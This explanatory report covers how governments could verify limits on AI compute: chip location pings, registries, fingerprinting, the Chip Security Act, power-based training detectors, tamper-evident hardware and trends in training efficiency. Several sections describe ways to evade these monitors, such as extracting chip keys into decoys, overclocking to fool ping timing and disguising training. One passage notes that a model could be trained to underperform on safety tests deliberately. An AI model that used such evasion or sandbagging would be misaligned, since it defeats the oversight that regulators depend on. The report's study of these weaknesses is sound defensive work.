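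The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of the two methods that passed, pings and physical inspections. According to Tavenner, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is strong evidence that pings are at least as cost-effective, provided the real situation resembles at least one of the scenarios, but it doesn't establish how much smuggling they would prevent. Feldgoise expects pings to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but he calls the size of the deterrent effect unknowable and says pings have serious limitations. The CSET team would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

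Inspections cost less if inspectors check a random sample. If a tenth of the chips at a large site are missing, checking 50 randomly chosen serial numbers would reveal at least one missing chip 99.5% of the time. If only 1% are missing, the same check would do so about 40% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a company that has sold off a large part of its stock, but it would often miss one that sells a few chips at a time. The inspections also need to be unannounced, because a company with a month's notice could borrow chips to replace the missing ones.

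How well the methods have to work depends on their purpose, because enforcement that preserves an American lead may still fail to rule out a secret project. Feldgoise says that export enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings, because preventing all smuggling is impossible. Stopping 90% of the estimated traffic would be a great success by that standard, but it would still let through 45,000 chips over two years. That is more than twice as many as the 20,000 H100s that could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. A secret project would have to gather those chips in a few places, and it would fall behind rivals with far larger clusters.

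### Registries and fingerprints

A ping shows where a particular chip could be, but a regulator also needs a list of all chips to know whether any are missing. IAPS describes a central registry that would record each chip's serial number, its buyer and where it is supposed to operate. Something similar already exists for mobile phones, which send the network a unique identification number so it can refuse phones listed as stolen.

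A registry alone would not have stopped the smuggling that Grunewald describes. It would have correctly listed the shell company in Malaysia as the owner until the chips left the country. Regular pings would let the regulator check the registry entry. IAPS thinks the combination would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state groups. That is encouraging for export control, but the likely cheats under a treaty against secret AI development include states.

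A well-equipped attacker could fake a chip's location by stealing its secret key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its security system to withstand advanced physical attacks. An attacker with the chip in hand might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope, then load it into a decoy at the approved address. The decoy would pass every ping while the real chip ran elsewhere. Attackers would have to repeat this for each chip, so it might not be worth the cost for a $30,000 chip unless they could do it cheaply in bulk.

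Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead, since no two chips are manufactured exactly alike. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, over and over. The order in which they reach it depends on tiny differences in the hardware, so a record of that order works as a fingerprint. The server also sends a random "seed" that determines which part of each unit takes part and how long it waits before starting. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so a cheater can't store one answer and reuse it.

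The manufacturer would run the program on every chip before sale, with many seeds, and record the resulting fingerprints. Later the server would send a chip one of those seeds, compare the new fingerprint with the recorded one, and time the reply as in an ordinary ping.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, using two seeds and ten runs per seed. They treated eight of each chip's ten runs as the factory record and used the other two to try to identify the chip. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound is 98.5%.

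That is a good result for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a small sample, and a larger one will contain more near-lookalikes. Tee and Happel also acknowledge several open questions, including whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or change location. Registration could be slow too. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so recording enough seeds for weekly checks over five years, at eight runs per seed, would occupy each chip for about 100 minutes before sale.

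The running time also creates a more awkward problem, because the server has to subtract 2.9 seconds of computing from the total to find out how long the signal travelled. If a cheat could make the program run just 1% faster, for example by overclocking the chip, the 29 ms saved would be enough to hide an extra 2,900 km, more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise the danger and say that establishing security would probably take several rounds of attempted attacks. Until then, fingerprints look more useful for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than for locating it from afar.

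### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to cover high-performance AI chips already under export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands within one. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether the chip has gone somewhere forbidden. Commerce would also have to require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering.

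The bill leaves the choice of mechanism open. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, presents this flexibility as a strength because offline data centres could use on-site audits instead of pings. But it could also make the law much weaker than it sounds. Periodic audits or inventories would count as well as pings, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists statements by the companies themselves as another option. CSET found inventory tools too insecure to recommend. Rehman, who has no legal background, sensibly complains that the bill describes the audits as "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice.

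The industry's main objection has been that the technology doesn't exist in a usable form. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said to him privately, though never in writing, that they could of course do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

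The narrower question of whether chips can report their location is largely settled. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is under a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years, and Huang told the Senate that not every customer or country would accept the tool. The association's description of "untested" is easier to defend if it means untested against people trying to cheat. The H100 demonstration and Fleet Intelligence show that the system works when owners cooperate, but not whether it would work against smugglers.

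The bill has not yet become law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to the *Politico* report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that Scott's approval was the last needed to include them, and cites Bloomberg's report that the defence package could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably pass in some form.

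If the final text keeps the March deadlines and becomes law this month, basic mechanisms would be compulsory by December 2027. The original bill allowed only 180 days. Stronger mechanisms could take until December 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to decide whether to require them. The first deadline looks comfortable. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks that could start within about a year, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that location tracking could take as little as six months.

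The March text also allows Commerce to keep a registry of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but doesn't require it to. Rehman argues that the registry should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. That seems right, although a treaty would need a much wider registry. The Act applies to exports, so its registry would leave out chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

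Chips exported before the deadline may also remain outside the system. Their share of compute abroad should shrink quickly if that compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the global rate Emberson reports, since one year's new chips would then make up about 70% of the total. The gap would not shrink in China, where operators have no reason to let chips already smuggled in, or chips made by Chinese companies, respond to an American server.

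## Can outsiders tell what the chips are doing?

Location checks can't show whether a chip is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Inspectors could find out by measuring physical effects, such as how much power the chip draws, or by using hardware that records what the chip does and reports it accurately. Researchers tested the physical approach in several experiments in 2026, with fairly encouraging results. Self-reporting hardware could reveal much more, but nobody has built most of it.

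### Why training leaves a physical trace

Training a model repeats the same cycle many times. Each chip runs some data through the model (the forward pass), works out how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and then exchanges results with the other chips so they all make the same update. Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they communicate. In a large cluster, thousands of chips do this in step, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The draw falls by about 30% during the exchange in published measurements used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

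Inference has no such steady rhythm. Requests arrive at random, and the server keeps adding new ones to its current batch and removing finished ones, so the rises and falls blur together.

Training on a text also takes roughly three times as much energy as reading it, because inference needs only a forward pass, while training adds a backward pass that needs about twice as much computation. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that an operator can shift this energy use around but can't avoid it without training less. The factor of three is less useful to an inspector who doesn't know how much text the chips are processing.

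### Reading a chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips have counters that continuously track temperature, power draw, memory use and similar quantities. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs included training, inference and ordinary computing such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. About half of the training runs were attempts to disguise training as something else. The counters contain no information about a model's weights or data, so a company could share the readings without disclosing either.

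The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to judge about 30 seconds of readings at a time. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of AI training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else. When they tested it on a chip model left out of the examples, accuracy on undisguised work still exceeded 99%, so a regulator might not need a new classifier for each new chip.

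A false-alarm rate of 3.06% would be far too high if every flag set off an investigation. With one reading every half-minute, or 2,880 a day, a single chip doing lawful work could produce about 88 false alarms a day. A practical monitor would have to combine many readings before alerting anyone. Even then, if violations were rare, most alerts would be false unless the combined readings had a very low false-alarm rate.

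Rahman and Tajdari then played both attacker and defender for five rounds. In each round the attacker invented new disguises and the defender retrained the classifier on them. By the last round the attacker could study how the classifier worked, and some disguises fooled that version up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on, but its accuracy on new disguises of the same sophisticated kind ranged from 43% to 87%.

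Rahman and Tajdari call this last round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. That seems too optimistic for a treaty, because a government would probably want to examine any monitoring software before allowing it into its data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that both sides vet the monitoring devices and use open designs. The 43% to 87% range may therefore be a better guide for a treaty inspector than the 98.2%, at least until the classifier is trained on the new disguise.

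The classifier did better at detecting training on several chips at once, which is how anyone would train a large model. It caught unfamiliar disguises of such training at least 99.6% of the time. But the largest test used eight chips, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

All of this depends on accurate counter readings. A cloud company checking on a customer can reasonably trust the readings because it controls the underlying software of the machines it rents out, but an inspector checking on the owner of the chips can't, because the owner could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need a tamper-resistant way of reading the counters, a signature that stops the owner from substituting or replaying old readings, and a start-up check that the monitoring software is genuine.

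### Measuring power from outside

Inspectors could avoid trusting the owner's readings by bringing their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of training and inference with 17 open-weight language models and of 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data.

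Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of four disguises and tested each disguise on a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. But they devised the rule after discovering which disguise worked best, so a new disguise might still evade it.

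The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At the upper end, a three-month run would take almost ten months. This slowdown is an advantage over relying on the chip's own counters, which a dishonest owner could falsify without slowing the training.

The drawback is that inspectors need physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site. The probes might not have to be very sophisticated, because the classifier did almost as well when it used only one in every 256 samples. It is unknown whether the method works on other types of chip.

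A single meter on a building's power supply would be much simpler to install. Kimpson and colleagues studied this option, but power records for whole AI data centres are proprietary, so they had to simulate them. Their simulation accounts for the fact that the rhythm of training drifts, for example when one slow chip holds up all the others. To follow it, they borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. The program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency in each piece. It then searches for the sequence of frequencies with the highest score, where

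score = average strength of the swings − penalty for changes in frequency.

Training scores highly because one strong rhythm persists even as it speeds up or slows down. Inference scores poorly because no single rhythm lasts.

When the simulated operator didn't try to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to about a third, so ordinary billing records would be useless for this.

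Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding training. Most barely worked, but the strongest hid it in up to 73% of the five-minute periods without slowing the chips. The researchers then combined the small amounts of evidence from successive periods and caught 44% of these runs within an hour and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Almost all of the remaining 13% would have escaped this test however long it continued.

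Hiding also made training less efficient. In experiments with a small language model on a real chip, the strongest hiding method needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss, or about 81% more after careful tuning. Another method needed 267% more, and within six hours the simulated meter had detected every run that used it.

These penalties would discourage a company that has to compete on cost, but a government determined to train in secret might accept them. If its compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the global rate Emberson reports, needing 93% more compute would delay it by a little over six months. The penalty could be quite different at frontier scale, since the test model had only 30 million weights.

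The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the simulated inference themselves and haven't checked it against real records. They also stress that the meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself. Some large batches of inference, or a chip's own power management, may produce a similar rhythm. Permitted small training runs would also trigger the detector. Equipment that smooths the power draw to protect the grid could erase the signal, in which case inspectors would have to put a meter between that equipment and the chips.

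### How much computing took place

Rules based on a compute threshold require inspectors to not only detect training but also measure how much took place. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), examines how well a power meter could do this. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used limits how many operations the chips could have performed, but the energy per operation varies widely. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the most energy-intensive operations used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, about 25 times as much as the least energy-intensive, which used 0.79. Most of the difference came from the precision of the numbers the chip was processing.

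An inspector who doesn't know exactly what the declared work should cost has to tolerate a range of readings, and hidden work can fit within that range:

maximum hidden work = energy the inspector can't account for / energy of the cheapest operation.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a power meter could miss hidden work equal to as much as 116% of the chip's capacity, even if inspectors had confirmed the number format of the declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip performs less precise operations faster. This worst case assumes that every condition favours the operator. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

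Inspectors could bring the limit down to about 34% by re-running the declared work on their own machines to measure how much power it uses. But this works only if they know the original chip's clock speed, and no method for checking that is ready. Without it, the limit stays close to 100%. The limit falls to 7.1% on the assumption that the hidden work resembles the real model layers the researchers measured, and to 5.9% with a tighter estimate of the chip's background power.

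A 5.9% margin could hide a lot of computation at a large site. If it applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, the hidden share could perform 10^25 operations in just under three weeks. Power measurements therefore look more useful for enforcing a ban on all training at a site than a limit on the size of training runs.

Detecting training may also become less informative. Ansari warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as they converge. Late in training, models already spend long periods generating attempts at a task before learning from the results. Detectors would need to be tested on this kind of training.

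### Chips that report on themselves

The most direct way to measure how much computing a chip has done would be to have the chip count it. H100s already count their operations, memory accesses and data transfers, mainly to help engineers find faults. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for on-chip metering but also the easiest to tamper with, because firmware can access them. They would be most useful where the cloud company cooperates with the regulator.

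A more ambitious design scatters thousands of security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops the chip from working properly until a new licence arrives. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that each circuit would need more than 40,000 transistors once it includes defences against physical attack.

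Counting is useful only if outsiders can believe the count, and attestation is meant to make that possible. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then signs a statement about the software it is running, using a secret key as in a location check, so outsiders can verify the statement without seeing the model. In principle, a company could show a regulator that it had run an agreed safety test on a particular model, and what the model scored, while keeping the weights secret.

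Nvidia already sells a version of this technology, called Confidential Computing, which protects customers' data from the company hosting it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that Nvidia's version did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. To cover a frontier training run, it would have to work across thousands of chips.

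As with location checks, an owner with a well-equipped laboratory might extract the key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the track record of hardware security as mixed at best. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

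### The FlexHEG design

A separate security processor would avoid some of these problems, because engineers could design it for security without slowing the AI chip's development. Petrie and colleagues describe such a design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), in work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", and all data entering or leaving the enclosure would have to pass through that processor.

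To check the size of a training run, each guarantee processor would count the operations on its own chip and send a signed, encrypted total to the others. Together they could certify that the run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the exact total. They could also report a chip's approximate location, or encrypt a model so that it runs only on other approved devices. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything. It could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

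The same processor could enforce rules as well as check compliance, for example by stopping a training run that several governments had not approved. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional, and most governments would more readily accept a system that only checks compliance.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says the guarantee processor would ideally keep up with the necessary calculations, including encryption of the data stream in some designs, and have a reliable clock for rules with time limits. According to Ansari, nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow an AI chip.

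Even a perfect FlexHEG couldn't reliably identify misuse, because a chip that searches software for security holes does the same calculations whether its owner wants to repair the holes or exploit them. A developer might also undermine certified safety tests by training a model to do badly on them deliberately. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of a FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, published research still describes FlexHEGs only as designs. Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured one or tested one against physical attack. The estimate may still be right, since it concerned how long the work would take, not when it would start. Petrie and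 colleagues expect early versions to use only locks, seals, simple sensors and security cameras.

### Six layers of verification

Verifiers don't have to rely on a single method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, describes six layers that could each provide largely independent evidence. The field is small, and the evidence for these layers often comes from the people who proposed them. Baker co-wrote both of the power-meter papers, and another co-author, Gabriel Kulp, worked on the current-probe study.

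Outsiders could use six layers of checks. Security features built into the chips offer the clearest view of what the chips are doing. Two other layers use separate devices. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Inspectors would also use analogue sensors, such as power meters, to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

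The sensor layer shows how the parts would fit together. A developer would declare its training runs and save snapshots of the weights along the way. Inspectors would pick random segments, repeat them on a cluster that both sides trust, and check whether the results roughly matched. If so, they could be fairly confident that the declared training took place. They would then compare the energy this training should have used with the meter readings to see whether the chips could also have done undeclared work. This last step is currently weak because of the large uncertainties Kimpson and colleagues found.

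The layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest. But their effectiveness is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A project with only a few trusted engineers would be much harder to expose this way than one with a thousand staff.

The layers are less independent politically than technically, because a government that expelled foreign inspectors would disrupt the taps, the sensors and the interviews at the same time. The expulsion would at least be conspicuous, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

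Inspectors could also make classification less important by limiting what a group of chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes letting, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code, and the setup would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would become less effective if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

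### What exists and what doesn't

Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version exists but a stronger one doesn't.

| Readiness | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud companies' usage records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
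| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Know-your-customer checks, location verification by ping, chip registries, workload detectors that withstand disguises |
| Needs research | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, attestation that withstands a hostile state, FlexHEGs, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only after several governments have signed |

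A national regulator could do quite a lot with the methods available now. For a treaty between rivals, however, Ansari finds that the most useful mechanisms are mostly the least developed. Physical inspection is useful for a treaty and available today, but inspectors can't watch every site all the time. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, so they would miss any secret progress by chip companies or intelligence agencies.

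Part of the assessment is already out of date. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload detectors against deliberate evasion, or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The experiments described above have since begun to do both. They don't yet justify moving disguise-resistant detectors into the top row, because none used more than eight real chips at once and the only test of a whole data centre was a simulation.

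Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop mechanisms built into chips, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the chips to be in use. If the companies started now, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The concentration of chip manufacturing gives governments the leverage to require such mechanisms, but Ansari thinks that concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

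Deployment might go faster than the estimate suggests. If compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip includes a meter, metered chips would provide about 90% of all compute after two years. The remaining 10% would still be a serious gap, since by one estimate Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Inspectors would have to track the older chips in some other way or wait for them to wear out.

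### Why evidence of tampering may be enough

The people being monitored would hold much of this hardware. Ansari argues that how much tamper resistance it needs depends on who they are. A company trying to avoid paperwork would mostly attack the software, which existing protections can in principle handle. Well-funded groups could attack individual chips with commercially available equipment. A state could use a specialised laboratory to open a chip and alter its circuits, and no enclosure is certain to keep such a laboratory out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also warns that existing tamper protections may be insufficient when the stakes are this high.

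To hide a large training run, a state would have to alter thousands of chips, which gives inspectors an advantage. If each alteration leaves a mark, inspectors can catch the state by examining a random sample, as they would when looking for missing chips. Ansari compares this with the IAEA's approach to nuclear material, in which inspectors rely on being able to detect tampering rather than on making it impossible.

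Suppose a state has 200,000 chips and has tampered with 20,000 of them. If examining a tampered chip reveals the tampering only half the time, an inspection of 100 randomly chosen chips would catch the state 99.4% of the time. If the state had tampered with only 2,000 chips, one inspection would catch it 39% of the time. But 2,000 H100s would need almost five months to complete 10^25 FLOP, and five monthly inspections would catch the state 92% of the time.

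The larger project is harder to stop in time because its 20,000 chips could finish the same training run in two weeks, between monthly inspections. Inspectors would almost certainly find the tampering afterwards, which may be enough to deter a government that fears the consequences. They would need more frequent visits, or seals that report a breach immediately, to interrupt the training.

Evidence of tampering is a much weaker protection for model weights. A thief might need to break into only one server to copy them, and would still have the copy after inspectors found the broken seal. To protect the weights, the enclosure has to keep intruders out, or at least erase its keys before they can reach the weights.

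Sampling can also fail if someone alters the design at the factory, because every chip would then contain the same flaw and none would show signs of tampering. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking some components apart and comparing them with the manufacturer's design documents. That would require chip companies to share designs they normally guard closely, and rival governments to agree on who may see them.

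## Will dangerous AI still need large, visible computing sites?

Inspectors can put meters and seals only on sites they know about. So far the largest training runs have been too big to hide easily. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a compute threshold works only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the threshold are harmless. Neither condition is secure, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, models trained with less compute can compensate by working longer on each task, and engineers have learned to train one model across distant sites.

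### How fast compute needs fall

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Researchers then improve their algorithms and data, so that each year the same capability needs only a third as much compute. It takes about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 10^25 after about two. Soon afterwards, a developer could reach it without crossing even the EU's threshold. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor r each year, a tenfold reduction takes

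years = log 10 / log r.

Nobody knows r precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, but different methods of calculation give anything from no improvement to fiftyfold. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho admits that this guess might change from one day to the next.

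The estimates vary so much because developers often don't publish their training compute, and because models soon get nearly perfect scores on benchmarks, which makes it hard to track progress on the same one for years. Most estimates also leave out much of the later training in which models learn to reason. A critic has argued that one of Ho's earlier papers may have overstated the growth rate by as much as nine times. But at least one direct comparison is consistent with the statistical estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does much better on a standard test of knowledge, which works out to a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The evidence seems to support a gain of several-fold a year, but not a more exact figure.

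A monitor should care most about how quickly followers can reach an ability that someone else has already demonstrated. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this rate from the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. At sixtyfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given level would fall tenfold in under seven months. The calculation relies on the author's subjective weights for the different levels, so it is best read as a high estimate.

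Ho is suspicious of even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, although the two designs look fairly similar. Better training data, including data generated by stronger models, may explain part of the gain. If so, a model trained with little compute often depends on an earlier one that took much more. That is a big help to developers trying to catch up, but less help to a secret project trying to get ahead of everyone else.

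Another possible explanation is that some improvements help mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but perhaps only a twentyfold gain for runs of 10^16 FLOP. This would help inspectors because small hidden projects would benefit less than large visible ones. However, a single H100 can perform 10^16 operations in under a minute, and the paper's largest experiments used only about 10^18. Nobody has measured whether runs of 10^26 FLOP similarly benefit more than runs of 10^24.

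The pattern might not hold under a treaty, either. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their budgets to keep growing. A lasting limit on compute would give them a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

For an inspector, the size of the building ultimately matters most. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, expected the run to last about three months. It uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, or 792 chips, and will total about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the EU threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training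 solve AI's power problem?*, 10 gigawatts would support about 51,000 such systems, so Marin's 11 need roughly 2.2 megawatts, about as much as 1,700 homes. Satellite photographs can reveal a 100-megawatt data centre, but a site of this size probably wouldn't stand out in them.

Marin publishes its code, data and training records, so it can be found without satellites. But if efficiency improved threefold a year, hardware like Marin's could produce a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today in a little over three years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, this would happen in about 19 months.

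### Running a model for longer

A trained model can use more compute on a task by reasoning longer or by making many attempts and picking the best. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts the inference compute needed by about a factor of ten. Conversely, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using perhaps 3 to 10 times as much compute on each task. A training-compute threshold set between them would cover only the larger model, even though both could do the same work.

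The exchange has limits, because extra attempts help little when a model can't recognise a good answer. It has still been large enough to change how companies build models. According to articles listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. The articles also report that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

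Ansari notes that current thresholds don't count inference compute. Lawmakers could try to include it, but a developer can't know before training how long users will run the model. A model might also be harmless when it answers in a second but dangerous when it works on one problem for a week. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose is also hard to count, since it typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

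Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if it can make models dangerously capable. But if that took a great deal of compute, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring them.

Whether that is reassuring depends on the danger. Someone planning a biological attack may need good answers to a few hard questions. Using ten times as much inference could mean running the same chips for ten days instead of one, which a power meter outside a registered data centre would not detect. A company with millions of users would pay for the extra inference on every request, so it has good reason to train a larger model instead. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms for running models become about three times as efficient each year, which would offset a tenfold increase in inference in about two years.

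But a government that wanted thousands of copies of a model to do AI research would need a large site for inference as well as for training. In Gan's model of a pause agreement, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, a hidden project with 1% of its rival's research compute would advance at a tenth of the rival's speed, even if both started with equally capable models. Gan chose this relationship rather than measuring it, but it suggests that a secret project would progress faster than its share of compute implies and still fall far behind an open one.

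### Training across many sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

Newer training methods reduce communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. The sites combine the changes and continue training. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model learns less from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and that, by simple extrapolation, training across 10,000 sites would require six times as much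 compute as training in one place.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two uses of these methods that are often confused in policy debates. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several sites. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computers and nobody is in overall control.

Large companies already split training runs across data centres, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 km apart, each with about 1,500 chips, and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site. Splitting a run makes its size harder to measure from one building's power supply, but it hides little, since a regulator could inspect both centres and add the totals.

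Decentralised training is more of a challenge for monitors because there may be no operator to inspect or order to stop. It has also been much smaller. A useful rule for comparing runs is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. The largest public run by compute still appears to be Covenant-72B from March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links. That comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. The contributors weren't using spare home computers. There were about 20 of them, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, according to Clark, in *ImportAI 449*.

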